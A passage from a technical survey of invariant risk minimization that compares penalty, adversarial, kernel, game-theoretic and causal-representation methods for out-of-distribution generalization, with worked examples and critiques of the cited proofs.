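The last term is the *excess risk*, the amount by which $w$ does worse than the best linear last layer in that environment. Khezeli and colleagues use this as the penalty and call the method IRMv2. Instead of fixing $w = 1$, they compute the best linear last layer for all training environments together, which has a closed form. The older penalty always lies between the new one times the smallest eigenvalue of $G_e$ and the new one times the largest, so the two can differ widely when the eigenvalues do. In the data model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the linear version of the new method also recovers an invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ environments, under slightly different conditions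 on how the environments vary.

The three-variable example shows a benefit and a drawback of the new penalty. With features $(X_1, c\,X_2)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the older penalty is $c^2\sigma^4$, which becomes tiny as $c$ shrinks even though a last layer could scale $X_2$ back up. The new penalty is $\sigma^4/(\sigma^2 + 1)$ for every nonzero $c$, or about 9.1 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, so shrinking the feature doesn't lower it. But because the penalty is flat in $c$ until it drops to zero at $c = 0$, its gradient doesn't move $c$ towards removing $X_2$.

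Khezeli and colleagues were responding to a nonlinear counterexample by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the representation includes spurious features only on rare inputs. If such inputs occur with probability $p$, the IRMv1 penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. Khezeli and colleagues prove that the Gram matrix is ill-conditioned in this case, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is far larger than its smallest. Their own penalty is more sensitive than IRMv1's, but it still vanishes as these inputs become rarer, because features that matter only on a fraction $p$ of inputs can change the average risk only by an amount of order $p$.

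IRMv2's experimental results are mixed. On a set of small synthetic problems with five invariant features, five spurious ones and three environments, IRMv2 had the lowest error on a classification task modelled on cows and camels. It also beat a reference method trained on data without the spurious correlation, which makes the result hard to interpret. On another classification task, its error was about 48%, no better than guessing, while IRMv1's was 22%. Across four image datasets, IRMv2 averaged 76.8% accuracy, IRMv1 75.4% and ordinary training 77.0%. On the reversed-colour environment of Colored MNIST, with settings chosen using test data, IRMv1 reached 63.3% accuracy and IRMv2 20.9%.

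## The view that invariance should hold against nonlinear last layers

IRMv2 measures violations differently from IRMv1, but it still compares the last layer $w$ only with other linear ones. Some researchers instead want $w$ to be optimal within a much larger class $\mathcal{W}$, ideally all functions of the features. This requirement would reject predictors whose errors cancel in the linear check, such as the earlier one with outputs 1 and 2. It would also not rely on the loss to make a fixed linear layer optimal among all functions. However, it is difficult to find a penalty that enforces this requirement.

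### Why the IRMv1 gradient does not extend to neural networks

IRMv1 checks whether a last layer is optimal by differentiating the risk with respect to it. To extend this to a nonlinear last layer, one could use a small neural network $w_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and penalise $\|\nabla_\theta R^e(w_\theta \circ \Phi)\|^2$. But as Arjovsky pointed out, a point where a neural network's gradient is zero may be only a saddle point.

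Two weights are enough to produce such a point. Let $w_{a,b}(z) = a\tanh(bz)$, and halve the squared loss to drop a factor of 2. Writing $\mathbb{E}_e$ for the average over environment $e$, the two derivatives of the risk are

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(w(\Phi) - Y)\tanh(b\Phi)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_e\big[(w(\Phi) - Y)\,a\Phi\,(1 - \tanh^2(b\Phi))\big].$$

At $a = b = 0$ both are zero in every environment, for any data and any $\Phi$. The predictor outputs zero there and has no penalty. If the feature correlates with the label, this point is a saddle, because $w(z) \approx abz$ nearby and some small changes to $a$ and $b$ lower the risk while others raise it.

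Away from the saddle, the gradient is still a weak test of optimality. Each derivative is an average of the prediction error times some function of the features. If the gradient vanishes, the error is uncorrelated with two functions, which depend on the current values of $a$ and $b$. A last layer with a thousand weights gives at most a thousand such functions, and these may not include one that would reveal a violation.

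### Full invariance as a condition on the errors

The earlier test-function condition avoids this obstacle because it varies the predictions and not the weights. For squared loss, let $f = w \circ \Phi$ and add a test function $h$ to the last layer. The risk changes from $R^e(f)$ to

$$R^e(f + h) = R^e(f) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_e[(Y - f)\,h(\Phi)] + \mathbb{E}_e[h(\Phi)^2].$$

The last term is never negative, so no change to the last layer can lower the risk once the error is uncorrelated with every test function.

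The same formula gives the size of a violation. Replacing $w$ by $w + h$ reduces the risk by $2\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)h] - \mathbb{E}_e[h^2]$. Let $m_e = \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi]$ be the average label given the features. Since $h$ depends only on the features, one can replace $Y$ by $m_e$ in the first term and complete the square:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)h] - \mathbb{E}_e[h^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[(m_e - f)^2] - \mathbb{E}_e[(h - (m_e - f))^2].$$

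The best test function is therefore $h = m_e - f$, and

$$\sup_h \Big\{ 2\,\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)h] - \mathbb{E}_e[h^2] \Big\} = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi] - f)^2\big].$$

This is the excess risk that Khezeli and colleagues used for linear last layers, but measured against all functions. It is zero in every environment exactly when $w$ satisfies full invariance.

With IRMv1's single test function, $h = f$, the penalty is $4(\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)f])^2$. If one restricts $h$ in the supremum to multiples $cf$ and chooses the best $c$, the result is

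$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)f])^2}{\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]},$$

which is the same quantity up to a scale factor. For the predictor with outputs 1 and 2, the average labels are 1.2 and 1.9 in environment A and 0.8 and 2.1 in B. The restricted supremum is zero in both. The full supremum is $(0.2^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.025$ in both, and the test functions that attain it are opposite in sign.

The argument carries over to logistic loss with labels $-1$ and $+1$, where Huh and Baidya show that $\tanh(f/2)$ replaces $f$ in the error. They also object to using the identity as the only test function, and extend the objection to mixtures of nonlinear basis functions. With squared loss and a single test function $h$ of the output, the condition in each environment is $\mathbb{E}_e[Y h(f)] = \mathbb{E}_e[f h(f)]$. The right-hand side depends on how often each output occurs in that environment, so it can differ between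 environments for reasons unrelated to the label. Full invariance links the environments only because each must match the same function $f$ at every point, and restricting $h$ breaks that link. Adding a few test functions to IRMv1 therefore doesn't solve the problem. A method needs either a class rich enough to find the best $h$ or a way to compare the environments directly.

### A second predictor that knows the environment

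One can directly test whether features are invariant by training two predictors on them and giving only one predictor the environment each example came from. If the features are invariant, this extra information shouldn't help. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to explain text classifiers. A network called the generator selects a short passage $Z$ of a text $X$, and the label has to be predictable from that passage alone. For a beer review with a high score for smell, the generator should select the passage about smell. But passages about taste also correlate with the smell score, and ordinary training can select those instead. The brand of beer could serve as the environment, since brands differ in which qualities they do well on.

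Chang and colleagues require the label to be independent of the environment $E$ given $Z$. In terms of conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the label, this means

$$H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z).$$

With enough capacity and data, the lowest cross-entropy loss that a predictor can reach is the conditional entropy given its inputs. So one can estimate both sides by training. Let $L_i$ be the loss of the environment-agnostic predictor, which takes only $Z$, and $L_e$ the loss of the environment-aware one, which takes $Z$ and $E$. The objective is

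$$\min_{\text{generator, agnostic}} \;\max_{\text{aware}} \;\; L_i + \lambda\,\rho(L_i - L_e),$$

where $\rho$ is an increasing convex function such as the identity. Training alternates between three updates:

1. The environment-aware predictor takes a gradient step to lower its own loss $L_e$, which widens the gap.
2. The environment-agnostic predictor takes a step to lower the objective.
3. The generator changes its selection to lower the objective, so it looks for passages that predict the label well and leave little gap.

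A toy problem from the same work shows how small the gap can be. A binary cause $X_1$ and a binary effect $X_2$ each match the label with probability 0.9. $X_1$ equals 1 with probability 0.5 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. The probability of a positive label given $X_1 = 1$ is 0.9 in both environments. Given $X_2 = 1$, it is 0.9 in the first and about 0.926 in the second. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the best agnostic predictor on $X_2$ has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.3239, and the best aware one about 0.3228. The gap of 0.0012 is under half a percent of the loss, so errors in training either predictor could easily hide it. But the loss on $X_1$ is 0.3251, which is 0.0012 more than the agnostic loss on $X_2$, so $\lambda = 1$ is just enough to make $X_1$ the better choice.

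The gap is closely related to the supremum over test functions. Under squared loss, let $\pi_e$ be the share of the data from environment $e$, and $\bar m$ the average label given the features in the pooled data. Then

$$\sum_e \pi_e\,\mathbb{E}_e[(m_e - f)^2] = \sum_e \pi_e\,\mathbb{E}_e[(m_e - \bar m)^2] + \sum_e \pi_e\,\mathbb{E}_e[(\bar m - f)^2].$$

The left-hand side is the test-function penalty. On the right, the first sum is the gap between the best agnostic and aware predictors, and the second is how far $f$ falls short of the best pooled predictor on the same features. Ordinary training of the last layer already reduces the second sum. The gap contains only the disagreement between environments, which avoids Huh and Baidya's objection. The predictor with outputs 1 and 2 matches the pooled averages, so its second sum is zero and its gap equals the whole penalty, 0.025.

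The measured gap is too small when the aware predictor is undertrained and too large when it overfits. It also lags behind the true gap because the generator changes the features while both predictors are still learning to use them.

A variant in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) compares predictors trained on different data. For each environment $e$, it trains one auxiliary predictor on all the other environments and another on $e$ alone. The penalty, called the regret, is how much worse the first predictor does on $e$ than the second. This resembles the actual task more closely, because the first predictor is trained without labels from $e$. However, the method needs two auxiliary predictors per environment, and there can be many environments in chemistry, where it groups molecules by their core structure, or scaffold. The structured version trains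 a classifier to recognise the scaffold, uses the classifier's gradients to perturb the features, and computes the regret on the perturbed features as well.

### Training the test functions

Instead of comparing two predictors, one can train a network to find the test function that exposes the largest violation. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, call their version FAIR, for focused adversarial invariance regularisation. Each environment has its own test function $h_e$, and the objective is

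$$\min_f \;\max_{h_e} \;\; \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f(X), Y)] + \gamma \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[(Y - f(X))\,h_e(X) - \tfrac12 h_e(X)^2\Big].$$

The second sum is half the expression derived above. If the $h_e$ can be any functions of the variables that $f$ uses, the maximum of the second sum is half the total of $\mathbb{E}_e[(m_e - f)^2]$ over the environments.

In FAIR the representation is a choice of input variables, and "focused" means that the test functions may use only the variables that $f$ uses. Without this restriction, the penalty would penalise the correct predictor. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the errors of the predictor $f = X_1$ correlate with $X_2$, with a covariance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A test function with access to $X_2$ could detect this correlation, and the penalty would push $f$ towards using $X_2$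 as well. Gu and colleagues point out that unrestricted test functions turn the regulariser into ordinary least squares.

The restriction makes the problem combinatorial, because every change in the selected variables changes the inputs of the test functions. FAIR handles this by giving each variable a gate that multiplies it by 1 (open) or 0 (closed) before it reaches $f$ and every $h_e$. The probability that a gate is open is trainable. A random 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so Gu and colleagues use the Gumbel trick, which replaces it with a smooth approximation that moves closer to 0 or 1 as training continues. In their linear experiments, each iteration updates $f$ and the gates once to lower the objective, then updates the test functions three times to raise it. Afterwards, one can select the variables whose gates open with probability above 0.9 and fit an ordinary regression on them.

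For neural networks, Gu and colleagues' theory uses test functions $h_e$ with two more layers than $f$ and twice its width, so that $h_e$ can approximate the difference $m_e - f$. They contrast this with IRM by comparing two parameter vectors, one per environment. A proper check would require the vectors to be equal, whereas IRM in effect requires only that their entries have the same sum. This stricter requirement is why they can prove that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the invariant regression, although the proof covers only variable selection, not learned representations.

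FAIR also needs a large enough $\gamma$. In the three-variable example, predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ has no penalty but a summed risk of 30. The best predictor that uses only $X_2$ has a coefficient of 30/31, a summed risk of 1.94 and a penalty of only 0.0037, because its ideal coefficients in the two environments are very similar. $X_1$ gives the lower objective only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 7,500. Gu and colleagues recommend a large value for causal discovery, such as 36, which would select the wrong predictor here. Their theorem allows for this, since it requires $\gamma$ to exceed a threshold that rises when spurious variables strongly bias the regression but their effect hardly varies between environments. However, nobody knows the ratio of bias to variation in advance.

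Choosing the test functions separately from the predictor also lets FAIR use knowledge of the form of the true relation. If one believes that $Y$ depends linearly on its causes, one can restrict $f$ to linear functions but let $h_e$ be nonlinear, for instance by adding the squares of the variables. A spurious variable may give errors that are uncorrelated with the variable but correlated with its square, and the penalty will detect this even with a single environment. With linear test functions, a single environment is never enough, because ordinary least squares already makes its errors uncorrelated with every variable it uses.

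### Kernels and a supremum in closed form

An adversary has to be trained because the best test function has no simple formula when it comes from a neural network. For functions that come from a kernel, it does. A kernel $k(z, z')$ measures the similarity of two feature values. Every kernel defines a space of functions and a norm on them, and for common kernels such as the Gaussian, a function that changes rapidly has a large norm. Limiting $h$ to functions of norm at most 1 gives

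$$\sup_{\|h\| \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E}_e[(Y - f)\,h(\Phi)]\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - f)(Y' - f')\,k(\Phi, \Phi')\big],$$

where the primes denote a second example drawn independently from the same environment. The formula holds because averaging the error against $h$ amounts to taking an inner product between $h$ and a fixed function, $\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)k(\Phi, \cdot)]$, and an inner product is largest when the two point in the same direction.

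To compute the penalty on a batch of data, one multiplies the errors of every pair of examples, weights each product by the similarity of the two examples' features, and averages the results. Errors of the same sign at nearby feature values raise the penalty. Training needs no inner loop, and the penalty is differentiable in $f$ and $\Phi$ if the kernel is. Each environment requires one kernel evaluation per pair of examples, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size.

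IRMv1 is a special case in which the kernel is the product of the two outputs, $k = f f'$, and the right-hand side becomes $(\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)f])^2$, a quarter of the IRMv1 penalty. For the predictor with outputs 1 and 2, this kernel gives zero penalty in both environments, while a Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(f-f')^2/2)$ on the outputs gives about 0.0064. The full supremum gives a larger value, 0.025, but on a different scale. A wide Gaussian kernel treats distant feature values as similar, so positive and negative errors partly cancel, while a narrow one leaves too few similar pairs in a batch to estimate the penalty well.

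Kernels can also compare entire conditional distributions. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, represents the distribution of $Y$ given the features in environment $e$ by an operator $C_e$, called a conditional mean embedding. The discrepancy between environments is

$$D = \sum_e \|C_e - \bar C\|^2,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average operator and the norm is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which generalises the root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. What this compares depends on the kernel one chooses for the label. A linear kernel on $Y$ compares only the means, as IRM does. A characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, compares the full distributions, and $D$ is then zero exactly when the label is independent of the environment given the features, provided the features have the same support everywhere.

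Patel also shows that no invertible change of features affects the criterion itself. Full invariance therefore rules out the rescaling that lets an optimiser shrink the linear penalty to almost nothing. However, a penalty computed from data with a fixed-width kernel still depends on the scale of the features.

Each $C_e$ has a closed-form estimate, but computing it involves inverting a matrix with one row and column per example. Patel used the estimates to test sets of variables, not to train a network, and found the tests hard to calibrate. Two natural designs wrongly rejected invariance in 49.3% and 100% of cases, against a nominal rate of 5%. Patel's final design reduced the excess but did not remove it. A kernel penalty in training doesn't need an exact error rate, but it relies on the same kind of estimates. Patel's results therefore suggest that a nonzero penalty may reflect estimation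 error rather than a true difference between environments.

### A game between environments

Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid penalties altogether. Each environment $e$ has its own last layer $w_e$, but every environment must predict with the average $\bar w$ of these layers. A set of last layers is a Nash equilibrium if no environment can lower its own risk by changing its own layer while the others stay fixed:

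$$w_e \in \arg\min_{u}\; R^e\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\Big(u + \sum_{q \neq e} w_q\Big) \circ \Phi\right) \quad \text{for every } e,$$

with $n$ the number of environments. For a fixed representation, *Linear Regression Games* (2020) describes IRM's game in the same way, with environments as players and last layers as their actions.

Equilibria match invariant predictors because each environment $e$ can turn the average into any function $v$ by choosing $u = n v - \sum_{q \neq e} w_q$. This requires a class of last layers that contains all such combinations, a property that Ahuja and colleagues call affine closure. At an equilibrium, then, no function $v$ can have a lower risk than $\bar w$ in any environment, which is the IRM constraint. Conversely, if some $w$ is optimal in every environment, setting every $w_e = w$ gives an equilibrium. The argument does not require linear last layers, which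 is why *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes the game as free of IRMv1's linear restriction and closer to the original constraint.

Training cycles through the environments. For each environment $e$, $w_e$ is updated by a gradient step to lower the risk of the averaged predictor on data from $e$, with the other layers held fixed. One can also update $\Phi$ to lower the summed risk, or leave it as the identity and train only the last layers. Ahuja and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the game can recover a predictor based on the label's direct causes even when $\Phi$ is the identity.

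If the only feature is the output of the predictor with outputs 1 and 2, the features aren't invariant and no equilibrium exists. For inputs with output 1, the best prediction is 1.2 in environment A and 0.8 in B. Suppose both layers start by predicting 1. A's best response is 1.4, which brings the average to 1.2. B's best response is then 0.2, which brings the average to 0.8. A's next response is 2.2 and B's is $-0.6$. A's layer keeps rising by 0.8 per round and B's keeps falling by 0.8, while the average alternates between 1.2 and 0.8.

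Bounding the last layers stops the divergence, but the resulting equilibrium needn't be invariant. With a large enough bound, A's layer at output 1 ends at the upper limit and B's settles where the average is 0.8. At output 2 the roles are reversed and the average is 1.9. In each case the average equals the smaller of the two predictions, so it is optimal in A only at output 2 and in B only at output 1. The unbounded game has no $\lambda$ to tune, but it gives no graded measure of how far a representation is from invariance, and oscillation during training can come from non-invariant features as well as from a poorly chosen step size.

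### Thresholds on the prediction

A method from October 2026 replaces the search for test functions with a fixed family of thresholds. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, start from a model in which $Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g_0(X)$. The squared error of the correct predictor $g_0$ then has the same average whatever value it predicts. They call a predictor $f$ invariant if

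$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))^2 \mid f(X) = t] \quad\text{is the same for all } t.$$

This notion of invariance differs from the two used so far. It concerns whether the size of the errors varies with the predicted value, which one can check within a single dataset. The "environments" are synthetic, created by reweighting the examples according to their predicted values so that high predictions become more or less common. The predictor is invariant if its risk stays the same under every such reweighting.

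Checking every reweighting would again require an adversary, but Yang and colleagues prove that thresholds are enough. Let $R = (Y-f)^2$ be the squared error and $\bar R$ its overall mean. If

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \bar R)\,\mathbf{1}\{f \le s\}\big] = 0$$

for every threshold $s$, then the average squared error is constant along the prediction. The Cramér–von Mises penalty, named after a classical distance between distribution functions, squares the left-hand side and averages it over thresholds drawn from the predictions themselves. The training objective is the risk plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

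The penalty also has an adversarial interpretation. Yang and colleagues prove that the objective equals a worst-case risk over reweightings, minus a term that penalises large reweightings, and that the worst reweighting has a closed form. Computing the penalty takes little more than sorting the predictions, so the running time grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ examples. Because a threshold has no useful gradient, they replace it with a steep sigmoid to train a neural network. The smoothed version compares pairs of predictions, so it loses the speed advantage of sorting, and their statistical guarantees cover only the exact version.

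With several observed environments, they compute the penalty in each and average the results. A predictor passes if, within each environment, its average squared error is the same at every predicted value, though this error may differ between environments. In the three-variable example, $X_1$ passes with an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

This criterion can accept a predictor that is not fully invariant and reject one that is. A predictor that is 0.1 too high at some outputs and 0.1 too low at others has the same squared bias everywhere, so with constant noise it passes even if those biases switch sign between environments. A correct predictor fails when the noise varies with the prediction. With labels 0 and 1, a classifier that outputs the true probability $p$ has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$.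 The penalty would push this classifier away from the true probabilities, so it suits regression with constant noise.

For Gaussian data the criterion is no stricter than the linear check. Yang and colleagues show that, for a linear predictor with jointly Gaussian, mean-zero inputs and noise, the condition simplifies to $\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)f] = 0$, the same equation that IRMv1 uses. In a single Gaussian dataset, ordinary least squares always satisfies this equation, even when it relies on effects of the label. With two environments, the equation singles out $X_1$ in the three-variable example, as it did for IRMv1. The method gets its power from non-Gaussian noise, which Yang and colleagues therefore used in their simulations. They can also combine the penalty with DRIG, which penalises increases in risk from one observed environment to another.

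### Equal means, equal distributions and the cost of checking

The methods differ in what must stay the same and in how much extra computation they need.

| Method | What must stay the same | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor gap | Full distribution of $Y$ given the features (only the mean, with squared loss) | One environment-aware predictor |
| FAIR | Mean of $Y$ given the selected variables | One test function per environment, plus gates |
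| Kernel penalty on errors | Mean of $Y$ given the features | All pairs of examples in each environment |
| Conditional mean embeddings | Mean or full distribution, depending on the kernel for $Y$ | One matrix inversion per environment |
| Game | Optimal last layer (the mean, with squared loss) | One last layer per environment |
| Cramér–von Mises penalty | Mean squared error along the prediction, within each environment | Sorting, or all pairs when smoothed |

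For a binary label, equal means are equivalent to equal distributions. The same is true for several classes if each is encoded as a separate 0 or 1. Chang and colleagues tested their method on binary labels, so in those tests their entropy condition is equivalent to full invariance.

In regression, whether a method requires equal means or equal distributions across environments can determine whether it accepts the right predictor. FAIR accepts $X_1$ in the three-variable example despite the change in noise variance. A gap method whose predictors model the full distribution of $Y$ would reject it, because the environment-aware predictor can use the environment to infer the distribution's width. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, define invariance by equal distributions and note that this differs from the original definition, which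 is based on optimal last layers. Gu and colleagues prefer equal means as the more realistic assumption, since noise levels often vary between data sources. This seems right under squared loss, because the best prediction is the mean and a stricter condition can only discard useful features. Equal distributions matter when the output must include a margin of error that stays valid in other environments.

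A richer class of test functions also needs more data, since a flexible $h_e$ can fit the noise in a small environment, which then looks like a violation of invariance. The adversarial methods are also unstable because they train networks against each other. Gu and colleagues observed highly unstable training even with linear predictors and linear test functions, so they refit the regression after selecting variables.

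No choice of test functions solves the earlier problem of environments whose features don't overlap. This problem becomes serious when the input reveals its source, as a medical image may reveal which hospital's scanner produced it. If $\Phi$ keeps that information, $f$ can use a separate rule for each hospital to match its average labels. The gap is then zero, no test function correlates with the error, and the game has an equilibrium. The predictor can therefore satisfy full invariance on the training environments even if it uses every spurious feature in the data.

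## The view that the causal variables should be identified first

An invariance penalty depends only on how features relate to the label in the training environments, so a model can satisfy it while using features that reveal which hospital an image came from. An alternative is to first identify the variables that generated the images. If these included the scanner and the disease, a learner could drop the scanner because it doesn't cause the label. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, call this approach invariant causal representation learning (iCaRL). They published a revised version in 2022 as *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. iCaRL replaces IRM's bi-level problem with three separate steps: recover the hidden variables, find the ones that cause the label, and fit a predictor to those.

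### Why a good fit does not reveal the hidden variables

iCaRL builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which models an input $X$ as generated by hidden variables $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$. A VAE has a prior $p(z)$ over the hidden variables, a decoder network that turns them into a distribution over inputs, and an encoder network $q(z \mid x)$ that estimates them from an input. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the inputs:

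$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(z) - \log q(z \mid x)\right].$$

Two VAEs can fit the inputs equally well and still learn different hidden variables. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spherical Gaussian prior. Rotating $Z$ leaves its distribution unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so the distribution of the inputs stays the same. If $Z_1$ were the shape of a digit and $Z_2$ its colour, a rotation by 45° would give two variables that each mix shape and colour equally, so no predictor could drop colour by dropping one of them. The paper shows that every prior over $Z$ alone has this problem.

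Hidden variables are identifiable if the data determine them up to stated, harmless transformations. Khemakhem and colleagues achieve this by using an additional observed variable $u$, such as a class label or a time index, and assuming that the hidden variables are independent given $u$. Suppose $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both have variance 1 at one value of $u$, but variances 1 and 4 at another. The rotated variables $(Z_1 + Z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(Z_1 - Z_2)/\sqrt2$ are uncorrelated in the first case but have covariance $-1.5$ in the second, so they violate the assumption. With enough variation in $u$, their identifiable VAE (iVAE) recovers the hidden variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. Neither matters much for prediction, because the predictor can learn to compensate.

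### The three phases of iCaRL

iCaRL uses the label $Y$ and the environment $E$ together as $u$. This conflicts with iVAE's independence assumption, because causes of the same label usually become dependent once the label is known. If $Y = Z_1 + Z_2$, then at $Y = 0$ a high $Z_1$ implies a low $Z_2$. In the first phase, Lu and colleagues therefore use a prior that need not factorise:

$$p(z \mid y, e) = \frac{Q(z)}{C(y, e)} \exp\left[T(z)^\top \eta(y, e)\right].$$

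This is a general exponential family. The vector $T(z)$ contains fixed functions of the hidden variables, called sufficient statistics, and $\eta(y, e)$ gives their weights for each label and environment. Some entries of $T$ depend on one hidden variable each, such as $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. The others are outputs of a neural network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and can depend on all the variables together. Lu and colleagues call the model NF-iVAE, where NF stands for "non-factorised".

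The normalising constant $C(y, e)$ is too hard to compute, so iCaRL trains the prior by score matching, which compares gradients of log-densities with respect to $z$. The constant disappears from those gradients. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with iCaRL, describes this step as "difficult to optimize in practice".

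*Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity* (2023) points out that NF-iVAE does not explicitly separate invariant hidden variables from those specific to an environment. Lu and colleagues do this in the second phase, by testing every pair of recovered variables for independence, with and without conditioning on the label $Y$. They select a set in which every pair becomes more dependent given $Y$, and treat its members as the direct causes.

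In the third phase, they fit the last layer $w$ to the causes by minimising the summed risk over the training environments. This is ordinary training, with no invariance penalty and no $\lambda$ to trade off against accuracy. In a new environment the encoder is of no use, because it takes the label and the environment as inputs. Lu and colleagues instead search for the hidden values that best explain the new input:

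$$\max_{z_p,\, z_c}\; \log p(x \mid z_p, z_c) - \lambda_1 \|z_p\|^2 - \lambda_2 \|z_c\|^2,$$

where $z_p$ are the causes and $z_c$ the remaining variables. (They print plus signs, which would reward large values, although they intend the terms to keep the values at a reasonable scale.) The search starts from values sampled from the training set and takes several gradient steps, after which $w$ makes a prediction from $z_p$.

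### What the theorems assume and promise

The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The hidden variables and the label form a causal graph without cycles, and each hidden variable depends on the label, the environment or both.
- The input is $X = g(Z) + \varepsilon$ with independent noise, and the mixing function $g$ is injective, smooth and the same in every environment.
- Given its direct causes, the label is independent of the environment. Lu and colleagues also allow a weaker version in which only the mean of the label stays the same.
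- No unobserved confounders link the hidden variables, label, input and environment.
- The prior has the form above, with at least two statistics per hidden variable.
- If $T$ has $k$ entries, there are $k + 1$ combinations of label and environment whose weights $\eta$ vary enough. Subtracting the first weight vector from the other $k$ must give an invertible matrix $L$.

Theorem 1 states that the hidden variables are then identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each. To prove it, Lu and colleagues take two models, with hidden variables $z$ and $\tilde z$, that give the same distribution of inputs for every label and environment. They equate the log-densities at each of the $k+1$ combinations and subtract the first equation from the others. Everything that doesn't depend on the label or environment cancels, including $Q$, which leaves $k$ linear equations. Inverting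 $L$ gives

$$T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c$$

for a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $c$. The last step uses second derivatives. No entry of $T$ has a nonzero mixed derivative in two hidden variables, so the map between $z$ and $\tilde z$ must act on each variable separately.

The ReLU outputs meet this condition because they are piecewise linear. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 4, the rotated model needs a term proportional to the product of its two variables. The theorem excludes the rotation because a ReLU network can't represent that product exactly. But a wide enough network can approximate it arbitrarily closely on any bounded region, so a rotated model can fit almost as well as the true one. The flexibility that lets the prior represent dependent causes therefore also weakens the evidence against wrong hidden variables.

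The same restriction can put the true prior outside the model. If $Y = Z_1 + Z_2$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_e^2$, the log-density of the causes given the label contains the term $-z_1 z_2/\sigma_e^2$. The factor $Q$ can include this term if the noise variance is the same in every environment. If the variance differs between environments, which the weaker version of the third assumption allows, the model's prior has the wrong form and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

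Theorem 2 states that training finds the true parameters in the limit of infinite data, up to the same transformations, provided the encoder is flexible enough and training reaches the optimum. Theorem 3 combines the two results to conclude that the encoder recovers the hidden variables. The published proof of Theorem 2 has a gap because it assumes that the score-matching loss reaches zero. This would make the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x, y, e)$ equal to the prior $p(z \mid y, e)$, so it would not depend on the input $x$. The best prior instead matches the encoder's distribution averaged over inputs with the same label and environment, and the loss stays above zero. The training procedure may still work, but the proof doesn't establish this.

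Lu and colleagues use these theorems and a result in Arjovsky's thesis to show that, with infinite data, iCaRL's predictor generalises optimally to all environments that satisfy the assumptions (Proposition 1). Infinite data here means unlimited examples from the training environments, which doesn't add label–environment combinations. The proposition gives no error bound for a finite dataset. It also concerns worst-case risk, so another predictor may do better in a particular new environment, for instance by using an effect of the label that doesn't change there.

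### Where the search for causes can fail

The pairwise test can select variables that are not causes, even when the hidden variables are recovered perfectly. Lu and colleagues claim that two variables become more dependent given the label only if both are causes, but their assumptions allow counterexamples. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent causes with variance 1, let $Y = Z_1 + Z_2$ plus independent noise of variance 1, and let $Z_3 = Z_2$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Then $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ are independent but become dependent given $Y$, although $Z_3$ does not cause $Y$.

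| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_1, Z_2$ | 0 | −0.50 |
| $Z_1, Z_3$ | 0 | −0.32 |
| $Z_2, Z_3$ | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Both $\{Z_1, Z_2\}$ and $\{Z_1, Z_3\}$ pass the test. A predictor based on the second set fails if a new environment changes the relation between $Z_3$ and $Z_2$.

The test can also miss true causes. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ start with correlation 0.5, conditioning on the same $Y$ changes it to about $-0.14$. The dependence gets weaker, so the test rejects the pair even though both variables are causes. Proposition 1 therefore needs either a further assumption about how the hidden variables relate to each other or a different test.

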